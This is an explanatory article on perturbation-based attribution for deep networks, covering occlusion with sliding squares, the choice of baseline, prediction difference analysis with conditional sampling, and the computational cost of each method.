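# Perturbation-based attribution: explaining a deep network's decision by removing parts of its input

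## What it means to explain a decision by removing part of the input

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a single decision of a trained machine-learning model by removing or altering part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. If removing one patch of a photograph sharply lowers the score for "dog", that patch mattered to the decision. Researchers use these methods mostly on deep neural networks, because people cannot tell from a network's many learned weights why a particular input led to a particular output. The inputs may be photographs, medical scans, text, audio or tables of data.

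Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this kind of explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes one circumstance and checks whether the effect disappears. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. Removing part of a network's input also tests for a cause, but only a cause of the model's output. For example, a network may label an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it, even though the snow does not make the animal a wolf.

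In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw which regions of each image had contributed to the prediction, only 3 still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small and the classifier's flaw was unusually obvious, but the result shows what people want from this kind of explanation.

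### One photograph and its class scores

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran Google's Inception network, an image classifier, on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The three most likely classes were "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. Explaining the top prediction means identifying which parts of the photograph produced the 0.32.

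To make the question precise, treat the classifier as a function. Its input x is an array of fixed height and width, with three colour values for each pixel. Its output is one number per class. The last layer of the network produces raw scores called logits, which can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Since 0.32/0.24 is about 1.33, the logit for "electric guitar" exceeds the logit for "acoustic guitar" by ln 1.33, or about 0.29. Some methods use a third scale, the log-odds of a class, log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the probability of the class with that of everything else. When the logarithm is base 2, log-odds are measured in bits, and a probability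 of 0.32 has log-odds of about −1.1 bits.

Now let f(x) be the output for one chosen class, on any of these scales, and let S be a region of the image. The relevance of S is

R(S) = f(x) − f(x with S removed)

A region's relevance is positive if removing it lowers the output and negative if removing it raises the output. A relevance map shows the scores of all regions over the image. A feature is whatever is removed as a unit, such as a pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a patch of adjoining, similar pixels), a word in a text or a column in a table.

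The relevance R depends on whether f is measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose that removing the dog reduces the "Labrador" probability to almost zero and leaves every other logit unchanged. In logits, the dog has zero relevance for "electric guitar". In probabilities, its relevance is about −0.09, because the remaining classes share the 0.21 that "Labrador" lost, and "electric guitar" rises from 0.32 to about 0.41.

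Probabilities also compress differences near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.83 and one from 0.32 to 0.16 are both 0.16 in probability, but they are 4.3 bits and 1.3 bits in log-odds. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the logit as the standard output. Other methods use the probability or the log-odds, so readers can compare two relevance maps of the same image only if they know what each map measures.

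### Removed means replaced

The term "x with S removed" in the formula is awkward because a trained network such as Inception takes an input of fixed size. Every position in the array must hold a number, so pixels can't be left empty. Setting them to zero doesn't remove them either, since zero is black in an ordinary colour image, and a photograph can contain a black patch.

Anyone who removes a region of an image has to put something in its place. The replacement rule specifies what to use: a constant colour, a blur, noise, pixels sampled from other images, or content from a generative model. The baseline is the state that stands for "feature absent", in the simplest case a constant such as grey. The formula compares the network's outputs on two complete images, the original and an edited one. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) makes the same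 point about sound, where every output under masking is a joint response to the remaining signal and the "fill".

One way to remove a feature completely is to train a separate network that never receives it. But that network has different weights, so its output is poor evidence about the original network's decision. This approach is also impractical at scale, because every combination of missing features would need its own network.

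Covert and colleagues give an exact condition for what counts as removing a part S of the input. If two inputs differ only within S, the model's output must be the same for both once S is removed. A grey square meets this condition. If one photograph shows a dog and an otherwise identical one shows a cat, covering the animal makes the two images the same. Blurring fails the condition because a blurred dog still differs from a blurred cat, and large shapes such as mountains survive a blur rather well.

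The condition is useful but weak. Grey, black and bright green all satisfy it but may give different relevance. A rule can also satisfy it and still miss something obvious. Covert and colleagues trained a 14-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose empty background has the value zero. The blank gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. With zero as the baseline, that gap always receives zero relevance, however much the network depends on it, because replacing zeros with zeros changes nothing.

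An edited image, such as a photograph with a flat grey square in the middle, may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on, and the network's output on such inputs is unreliable. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give an example in *RISE*. If a tester restores an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas, the classifier may report a balloon with high probability because of the oval shape, which the editing created. A change in the output after a removal can therefore mix the effect of losing the information in S with the network's response to the replacement, and the subtraction cannot separate them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) concludes that where predictions on such edited inputs are incorrect, the relevance scores computed from them cannot be trusted. That seems right, but how often the predictions are wrong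 depends on the network and the replacement rule.

### Three choices in every method

Covert and colleagues reviewed 26 published methods and found that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which output it observes, and how it summarises the changes in that output as scores. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. Four methods that recur in this literature make these choices as follows.

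| Method | What replaces the removed feature | Output observed | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A constant, such as grey or zero | Score of the class | Removing one region at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | Sampled values that fit the neighbouring pixels | Log-odds of the class | Removing one patch at a time and averaging over the samples |
| LIME, for images | Grey superpixels | Probability of the class | Weights of a linear model fitted to many random removals |
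| RISE | Zero, with soft edges | Probability of the class | Average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible |

Occlusion is the oldest of the four methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of a photograph with a grey square to check whether a classifier located the object or only used its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues published prediction difference analysis for deep networks in 2017. Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME, and Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE. Occlusion with a zero baseline is similar to RISE, and the two differ mainly in the last column of the table.

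The "summary" in the last column is necessary because the full set of outputs is too large to compute or read. An image cut into 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possible combinations of present and absent features, and the network has an output for each. Removing one superpixel at a time takes only 51 runs, including one for the original image, but the resulting scores contain no information about how features work together. Methods that remove many features at once, including those that compute Shapley values (a feature's contribution averaged over all orders of adding the features), are designed to recover some of this information by sampling.

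Covert and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in practice by combining six ways of removing features with five ways of summarising the results. They applied all 30 combinations to one model, which predicted from 12 facts about a person whether they earned over $50,000. Across 256 people, filling in a default value (the mean or the most common value) and drawing a value at random from the feature's whole range produced very different explanations from the other four removal rules. Among the summaries, the RISE-style average was the outlier. The other four removal rules roughly agreed, but this is only partly reassuring. The model was a set of decision trees on a small table, and two of those four rules gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the features hardly depended on one another. On the digit images, where neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other, Covert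 and colleagues saw larger differences in the one example they showed in full.

Attribution methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a relevance map means little unless its author states them.

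*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* treats all the logits together as a point in space and draws a straight line from the output for a fully masked recording to the output for the original. Under partial masking, 41 to 77 per cent of the displacement lay off this line, whereas one might expect the output to stay near it if partial masking only weakened the evidence. A method that records one number per mask, such as the score for a single class, cannot detect the displacement off the line.

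### Removal compared with gradients

The main alternative to removal is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) presents it as a first-order Taylor approximation. Near the image x₀, the score is roughly w·x + b, where w is the derivative at x₀, and the entries of w rank the pixels. Removal measures the effect of a large change, and the two methods can disagree completely. For example, a detector's score might stay at its maximum as long as half of a dog's face is visible. Dimming one pixel slightly then has no effect, so the gradient is zero all over the face, yet covering the whole face reduces the score to zero. Gradients also require access to the inside of the network, whereas removal needs only inputs and outputs, as Petsiuk and colleagues stress, so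 it works on closed models. However, a gradient takes only about one extra pass through the network, where removal may require thousands of runs, and a tiny change keeps the input close to a real photograph. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) rates removal as closer to faithful attribution than gradients alone, because it measures what the model does when evidence is present or missing. This argument holds as long as the model's behaviour on the edited image is meaningful.

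### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a relevance map reflects what the network relies on, which may differ from what looks sensible to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road, but scoring the map against a hand-drawn box around the car would count that as an error. They instead proposed the deletion test, which removes pixels from most to least relevant and tracks the probability of the class. A steep early fall suggests that the map is faithful. The insertion test restores pixels in the same order, and a steep rise suggests the same. Both tests need their own rule for replacing removed pixels, and Covert and colleagues warn that they can favour explanations made with the same rule.

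## Sliding a grey square over a photograph

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded how their network responded at each position. They wanted to see whether the network relied on an object's surroundings, as the wolf classifier had relied on snow.

Their classifier was a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. A feature map is internal to the network, not a map of removable parts of the input. The network took a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and passed it through five convolutional layers and two layers of 4,096 units each before the softmax. Zeiler and Fergus trained it for about 12 days on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection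 labelled with 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the network's five most likely classes for 16.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 18.2 per cent for the earlier network they had based it on, which was trained on the same photographs.

For every position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity of the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The last measurement checked another method in the same paper, which projects a feature map's activity back onto the pixels to show what activated it. Covering the part of the photograph shown by the projection reduced the map's activity, as expected if the projection is right.

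### Three photographs

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

The second photograph shows a car, and its correct label is "car wheel". The strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel. At some positions of the square, the top prediction changed to "racer", "cab" or "police van". The third photograph contains several objects, including an Afghan hound. The strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. The probability of "Afghan hound" reached only about 0.25, and moving the square produced nine other top predictions, among them "Irish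 setter", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

The car and hound examples show why it is risky to explain a decision by looking at the most active part of a network. The classifier combines many feature maps, and the most active one may contribute little to the class in question.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and does not rely only on the broad scene. Three photographs show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence about the network in general. A fall in probability when the object is covered also does not show how much the surroundings contributed. Another fifth-layer feature map in the same network responded to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it, so the network did compute something about the surroundings.

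### The same eye in five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to ask whether the network relates the same facial part across different dogs, although nobody had programmed it to do so. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part in each, for example the left eye. For picture i, let xᵢ be the list of activations in one layer for the original and x̃ᵢ the list for the masked version. The change is

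εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They then compared the signs of these changes for every pair of dogs:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists differ. A low Δ means that hiding the part pushed the same activations up and the same ones down in every dog. For comparison, they also masked random parts of each dog. Their averaged scores were:

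| Part masked | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than masking a random part. The evidence for the nose is less convincing because its range overlaps with the range for random parts. By layer 7 the difference has almost gone. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. With only five dogs, the result is suggestive at best, and the test does not appear in the 2014 conference version of the paper.

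### The algorithm and its cost

Zeiler and Fergus gave neither the size of their square nor the distance it moved each time, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly from the paper. Later software makes both explicit. Captum, a library for explaining models built with the PyTorch framework, implements occlusion as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record f(x), the output for the chosen class.
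2. Place the square in one corner of the image and set every pixel under it to the baseline.
3. Run the network again and subtract the new output from f(x). The difference is the relevance of the covered region.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until the squares have covered the whole image.
5. Give each pixel the average relevance of all the squares that covered it.

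The stride can't be larger than the square, or some pixels would never be covered. Zeiler and Fergus skipped the averaging in step 5 and plotted one value for each position of the square.

PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a square of 45 by 45 pixels and a stride of 9. On a 224 by 224 image, the left edge of the square starts at pixel 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 180, where the square extends one pixel past the image and Captum crops the excess. That makes 21 positions across and 21 down, or 441 in total. Each position needs one forward pass and the original image needs another, so one relevance map takes 442 passes. A stride of 1 would take 32,401 passes, and a stride of 45, with no overlap, would take 26.

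A small stride gives a smoother map but can't recover detail lost because of the square's size. Suppose the output depends on a single pixel near the centre of the image. At the tutorial's setting, 25 different squares cover that pixel, and together they span an area of 81 by 81 pixels. The map therefore shows a broad blob that fades towards its edges.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, warns that small masks can amplify noise and give unstable scores, whereas large ones may remove several features at once. According to the review, occlusion also takes too much computation to use on more than selected tiles of a slide. Even so, researchers commonly use it on prostate cancer and other tissue images. The flood-detection study of 2026 measured how much the size of the square changes the map for one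 current network.

### How the baseline shapes the result

The colour of the square matters too, and a linear model is the easiest place to see why. Its output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If a pixel has the value x and the weight w, replacing x with the baseline b changes one term of the sum from wx to wb. The relevance of the pixel is therefore

R = wx − wb = w(x − b)

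Let w = 1 and x = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the same model, image and pixel, the relevance is +0.5 with a black baseline, 0 with a grey baseline of 0.5, and −0.5 with a white baseline.

Each figure correctly compares the output for this mid-grey pixel with the output for a different replacement, so relevance depends on the replacement as well as the pixel. A region that already matches the baseline looks irrelevant, as the blank gap at the top of the handwritten 4 does, and the same region can count for or against a class depending on the colour of the square.

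For a region of several pixels, the relevance is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − b), so changing the baseline from b₁ to b₂ shifts it by (b₁ − b₂) times the sum of the weights. The choice of baseline matters a lot when the weights have the same sign and has no effect when they sum to zero. A filter that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour has weights of +1 and −1, which sum to zero. Convolutional networks contain many edge filters, so the colour of the square might hardly affect them.

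The border of the square adds four straight edges and four corners that were not in the photograph. On a white wall with a pixel value of 0.8, the edge filter gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 everywhere. If the border of a grey square with a value of 0.5 runs between the filter's two pixels, the filter gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a black square, it would give 0.8. The strength of the added edges and corners depends on the contrast between the square and its surroundings, so the same grey square has a sharp outline on the white wall and is almost invisible on a grey road. Part of the measured relevance of the wall may therefore be a response to the outline.

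Software defaults can hide the choice of colour. Captum fills the square with zeros unless the user specifies another value. Zeros are black in a raw image but grey in PyTorch's tutorial, because the code first subtracts the average colour of ImageNet photographs from every pixel.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, directly tested how the colour of a covering affects networks. They laid stripes across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs, always in the same places, and made them black, a colour taken from the object or a colour taken from the scene. Classical convolutional networks did worst with the black stripes. Most of the transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate patches of the image, tended to do worse with colours from the image than with black. People showed the same trend in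 a simpler task, in which 165 participants judged whether two pictures in succession showed the same kind of object. They were right 87.4 per cent of the time with black stripes and 85.5 per cent with scene-coloured ones.

The stripes hid the same pixels in every version, so their position can't explain the differences. A stripe in the object's own colour complicates the comparison by restoring a little information, and King and colleagues measured accuracy, not relevance. Still, the reversal between types of network makes it unlikely that any one colour is neutral for all of them.

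### Random pixels

An early alternative was to fill the square with noise. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered part of each photograph with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels and moved it 3 pixels at a time, producing about 5,000 edited copies of each image. They wanted to find the region of the image that affects a single unit inside the network, rather than explain a class score. They therefore recorded the change in that unit's activation at each patch position and averaged the resulting maps over the images that activated it most. In the last pooling layer of a network trained on scenes, the architecture allowed a unit to respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged only 72 pixels.

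Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a patch of one colour might affect the output unpredictably, while random pixels are less likely to introduce a new feature by accident. Their experiments showed that the colour of the square affects the apparent importance of what it covers. Their software lets the user fill the square with either a chosen colour or random values.

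Noise reduces the problem of the flat patch, but the linear example shows that the score still depends on the baseline. If the replacement values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5, and the average relevance is w(x − 0.5), the same as with the grey square. A single run can give the pixel in the example any score between −0.5 and +0.5, so noise also requires averaging over repeated runs. Patches of static are also rare in photographs.

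### What a baseline should stand for

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, argue that a baseline should represent "missingness", the absence of information about a feature, and that a fixed value often fails to do so because it already means something. Their example is a medical model that uses a patient's blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero does not mean "no value". If a patient did have a blood sugar of zero and the model correctly predicted great danger, an explanation with a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no importance.

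They make this argument about integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by x − b. For a linear model this gives w(x − b), which is also what occlusion gives. On a deep network the two methods can give different maps, but both assign zero to any part of the input that matches the baseline.

A common requirement is that the baseline be neutral, meaning that an image consisting only of the baseline gives the network almost no evidence for any class, but this isn't enough to settle which baseline to use. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tried black, grey, white and heavily blurred baselines, among others, on ResNet-50, a standard network. They used the random masks of RISE instead of a sliding square. In one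 photograph the number of people highlighted changed with the baseline, and in another the emphasis moved from a bird's left wing to its feet. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

Sturmfels and colleagues find a drawback in each of several replacements for the constant colour. Moving every pixel as far as possible from its actual value guarantees a difference but leaves a great deal of information about the original in the baseline. Blurring seems closer to what people mean by missing information, but it favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when averaged with them. Random noise matches some of the original pixels by chance, and those pixels look unimportant unless one averages over many draws.

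Trying several baselines and keeping the one whose map best outlines the object is a poor way to choose a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show this using handwritten digits with an added patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the correct digit. A network trained on these images was over 99 per cent accurate and relied heavily on the patch, so a faithful map highlights that corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, traces the digit neatly and produces a more convincing picture.

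They end without recommending a best baseline. Their most principled candidate is to fill in an unknown pixel with values from real training images and average the results. The user must then choose a distribution instead of a colour, and decide whether the sampled values should fit the rest of the photograph. Prediction difference analysis tries to ensure that they do.

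## Prediction difference analysis: replacing a patch with plausible samples

Prediction difference analysis fills a removed region with values that could plausibly have been there, runs the network on each version and averages the outputs. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) proposed the idea in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* for any classifier that outputs probabilities. They compare p(c|x), the probability of class c for the complete input x, with p(c|x₋ᵢ), the probability of c if the value of feature i were unknown. Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i.

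### Making a feature unknown

The classifier outputs p(c|x) directly, but p(c|x₋ᵢ) takes more work. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko suggested three ways to get it:

- mark the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow;
- retrain the classifier without the feature;
- keep the classifier, fill in each value the feature might have had, and average the outputs.

Only averaging suits deep networks, since an image network needs a number at every position and retraining it for each pixel is impractical.

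The average is

p(c|x₋ᵢ) = Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ) · p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ = v)

The sum runs over all the values v that feature i could take. Each term is the classifier's output with v filled in, multiplied by the probability of v given the rest of the input. The equation is exact for true probabilities, but a network's outputs are estimates, so the average only simulates the absence of the feature.

The hard part is p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ), because it requires a model of how each feature depends on all the others. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided this by treating feature i as independent of the rest:

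p(c|x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v) · p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ = v)

This is marginal sampling, in which each value is weighted only by its frequency in the data. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applies it to images by copying pixels from the same location in other photographs.

Both versions meet the condition for removal that Covert and colleagues set, because the average depends only on x₋ᵢ.

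### Weight of evidence

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered several ways to compare the two probabilities, including plain subtraction. Zintgraf and colleagues adopted the weight of evidence, which is the difference in log-odds:

WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c|x) − log₂ odds(c|x₋ᵢ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier gives a class the probability 0.8, and four equally likely replacements for one feature give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. The calculation goes as follows:

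1. The mean of the four outputs is 0.55.
2. The odds with the original feature are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
3. The odds without it are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, and log₂ 1.22 = 0.29 bits.
4. The weight of evidence is 2 − 0.29 = 1.71 bits.

Each bit doubles the odds, so a score of 1.71 bits means the feature multiplied the odds of the class by about 3.3. A negative score means the feature is evidence against the class.

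Log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. To prevent this, Zintgraf and colleagues apply a Laplace correction to each probability before taking the odds:

p ← (pN + 1) / (N + K)

N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes, the correction changes the score in the example by less than 0.01 bits. It turns a probability of 1 into about 0.9992 (log odds of 10.3 bits) and a probability of 0 into about 1 in 1.3 million (−20.3 bits), so no feature can score more than about 31 bits in either direction.

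### Sampling from the surrounding pixels

Treating a pixel as independent of the rest of the image is a poor approximation. An early version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky, which is very unlikely even if red is common across all photographs. Marginal sampling doesn't take the surrounding pixels into account, so it will often put red pixels, or a whole patch from someone's jacket, into the sky.

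Zintgraf and colleagues replaced marginal sampling with conditional sampling, using two assumptions about images. The first is that a pixel depends most strongly on a small neighbourhood around it, so the sampling model can use only that neighbourhood. The second is that this relation is the same everywhere in the image, so one model works for every position.

These assumptions make the problem much smaller. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 values, so a table of how each value varies with every other would have about 2.5 billion entries. The same table for a 14 by 14 pixel patch has 38,416 entries.

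The assumption about position fails for brain scans aligned to a common template, because the same coordinates hold roughly the same part of the brain in every scan. Zintgraf and colleagues divided such scans into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells and conditioned on the cell as well as the neighbourhood. They found the results slightly easier to interpret.

They modeled a patch with a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many variables. It is defined by an average value for each pixel and a covariance for each pair of pixels, which measures how much the two vary together. They estimated the averages and covariances from patches of ImageNet photographs.

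To replace an inner patch of 10 by 10 pixels, they condition on the 96 other pixels of the 14 by 14 outer patch, which form a ring two pixels wide. Let r be the actual values in the ring, and let μ and ρ be the average values of the inner patch and the ring. Let P be the covariance within the inner patch, B the covariance within the ring, and A the covariance between the two. By a standard result, the replacement then follows a normal distribution with

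mean = μ + A B⁻¹ (r − ρ)

covariance = P − A B⁻¹ Aᵀ

The mean continues the ring inwards, so a blue ring gives a blue patch. The covariance does not depend on the ring's values r, so the samples vary around their mean by the same amount whether the ring shows smooth sky or tangled fur. As a result, sampled sky will tend to be rougher than real sky, and sampled fur will be too smooth. The samples are plausible only under a simple model that uses two pixels of context in each direction.

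In *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, Zhou and Kainz (2018) similarly point out that the normal distribution is not a good model of natural images and that similar local patches can mean different things in different contexts. A ring of beige pixels could surround sand or skin, and this model can't distinguish the two.

### Removing patches instead of pixels

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko removed one feature at a time. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel among tens of thousands, so they remove a k by k patch of pixels at once. Where patches overlap, they average the scores, as Captum does for occlusion.

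A patch's score is not the sum or average of the scores its pixels would receive individually. If either of two neighbouring pixels is enough to indicate an edge, removing one may change nothing while removing both changes a great deal. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies the patch score as a "full joint effect", which includes what the pixels contribute together and what they contribute in combination with the rest of the image.

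Small patches give sharp maps whose positive and negative scores are hard to interpret, while very large patches give blurry maps. Zintgraf and colleagues chose a patch size of k = 10 for ImageNet photographs as a compromise.

### The algorithm step by step

With an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an inner patch of 10, an outer patch of 14 and 10 samples per patch, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Create two grids of zeros the size of the image, one for the total scores and one for counts. Run the network on the original image to get p(c|x).
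2. Place the inner patch in one corner of the image. Make a copy of the image and set a running sum to zero.
3. Choose an outer patch that contains the inner patch and is as nearly centred on it as possible. At the border of the image it can't be centred, so all the conditioning pixels lie on the inward sides.
4. Draw a replacement for the inner patch from the normal distribution, given the other pixels of the outer patch. Write it into the copy, run the network and add the probability of class c to the running sum. Do this 10 times.
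5. Divide the sum by 10. The result estimates the probability of the class with the patch unknown.
6. Compute the weight of evidence. Add it to the total of each of the 100 pixels in the patch, and add 1 to their counts.
7. Move the inner patch by one pixel and repeat steps 2 to 6 until it has visited every position.
8. Divide each total by its count. The resulting grid is the relevance map.

The loop is the same as in occlusion with a stride of 1, except for the sampled replacements in step 4 and the log-odds in step 6.

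As in occlusion, the overlap between patches blurs the map. A pixel well inside the image belongs to 100 patches, which together span 19 by 19 pixels, so relevance can spread past the edge of an object into the background. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018) criticize this spread in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*.

Zhou and Kainz call the use of only 10 samples per patch a source of error, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more. The averaging in step 8 helps reconcile these views. In the worked example, the four outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so with 10 samples the mean would be uncertain by about 0.04 and the weight of evidence by about 0.24 bits. That error is sizeable for one patch, but a pixel's score averages 100 patches with separately drawn samples, which would cut the error to about 0.02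 bits if the patches were similarly noisy. A corner pixel belongs to only one patch, so averaging does not reduce its error.

Drawing more samples also can't correct a poor patch model. It only gives a more precise average over the wrong replacements.

### Hidden units

Zintgraf and colleagues also extended the method to units inside the network. Let h be the list of values in one layer and z(h) the value of a unit in a later layer. To measure how much hᵢ matters to z, they average z over the values that hᵢ might have had and subtract:

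ADᵢ = z(h) − E[z(h₋ᵢ, hᵢ)]

E stands for the average over hᵢ given the other values in the layer. They call the result the activation difference. If a unit has the value 5 for the original photograph and 3, 4, 2 and 3 for four replacements, the average is 3 and the activation difference is 2.

The weight of evidence does not work here, because a unit's value is not generally a probability and so has no odds. For the same reason, they use the activation difference to explain a logit. If the earlier layer is the input image itself, the result is a map of the pixels that raise or lower one hidden unit. For a whole feature map, they compute the image's relevance for every unit in the map and average the results.

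### Hundreds of thousands of runs

A 10 by 10 patch fits into a 224 by 224 image at 215 positions across and 215 down. With 10 samples at each position, one relevance map takes

215 × 215 × 10 = 462,250

runs of the network, plus one for the original image. Occlusion at the settings of PyTorch's tutorial takes 442, about a thousand times fewer.

Zintgraf and colleagues reported that, on a graphics processor, the analysis took an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, which were standard networks at the time. At 70 minutes each, 100 photographs would take almost five days. An earlier workshop paper by Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), which used 20 samples per patch instead of 10, reported half an hour, one hour and five hours for the same networks.

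Zhou and Kainz measured how long the same three networks take to process a batch of 160 images. They rounded the number of positions up to 224 by 224, which gives 501,760 runs, or 3,136 batches. Multiplying this by their batch times gives a rough check on the reported figures:

| Network | Time per image, Zintgraf and colleagues | Time per batch of 160, Zhou and Kainz | Time for 3,136 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
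| AlexNet | 20 minutes | 0.34 seconds | 18 minutes |
| GoogLeNet | 30 minutes | 0.63 seconds | 33 minutes |
| VGG | 70 minutes | 3.30 seconds | 172 minutes |

The times are close for the two faster networks but differ by a factor of about 2.5 for VGG, so absolute times depend heavily on the hardware and software. Zhou and Kainz needed about five more minutes to draw the samples on an ordinary processor, so almost all the time for VGG is spent running the network.

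### Faster versions change the replacement

Zhou and Kainz reduce the computation by a factor of about 10. They fill each patch once with the mean of the normal distribution and run the network once, instead of drawing 10 samples per patch. The network's output for this average input replaces the average of its outputs over the samples.

For a linear layer, the average output equals the output for the average input. The two can differ at a ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the average output is 5, and so is the output for the average input. If its input is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the average output is 0.5, but the output for the average input is 0. The shortcut of using the average input is therefore accurate when the replacements change the values inside the network only slightly.

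At the final softmax, the shortcut amounts to averaging logits instead of probabilities. In the worked example, assuming only two classes, this changes the mean from 0.55 to 0.553. But if three samples gave 0.99 and one gave 0.01, the mean probability would be 0.745 and the shortcut would give 0.91, lowering the patch's relevance by about 1.8 bits.

Zhou and Kainz tested the approximation on 200 random photographs by comparing it with an average over 500 samples at one fixed position. With AlexNet, the error was very close to zero for more than half of the photographs. However, a fixed position often contains background, and replacing background may hardly change the output under either method, so the test is less informative about the patches that matter most.

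The shortcut also makes the replacement less plausible, because the average of many plausible patches is a smooth smear, which real photographs seldom contain in the middle of fur or grass. The average does have one advantage over an ordinary blur. It is computed from the ring alone, so it retains nothing of the removed patch.

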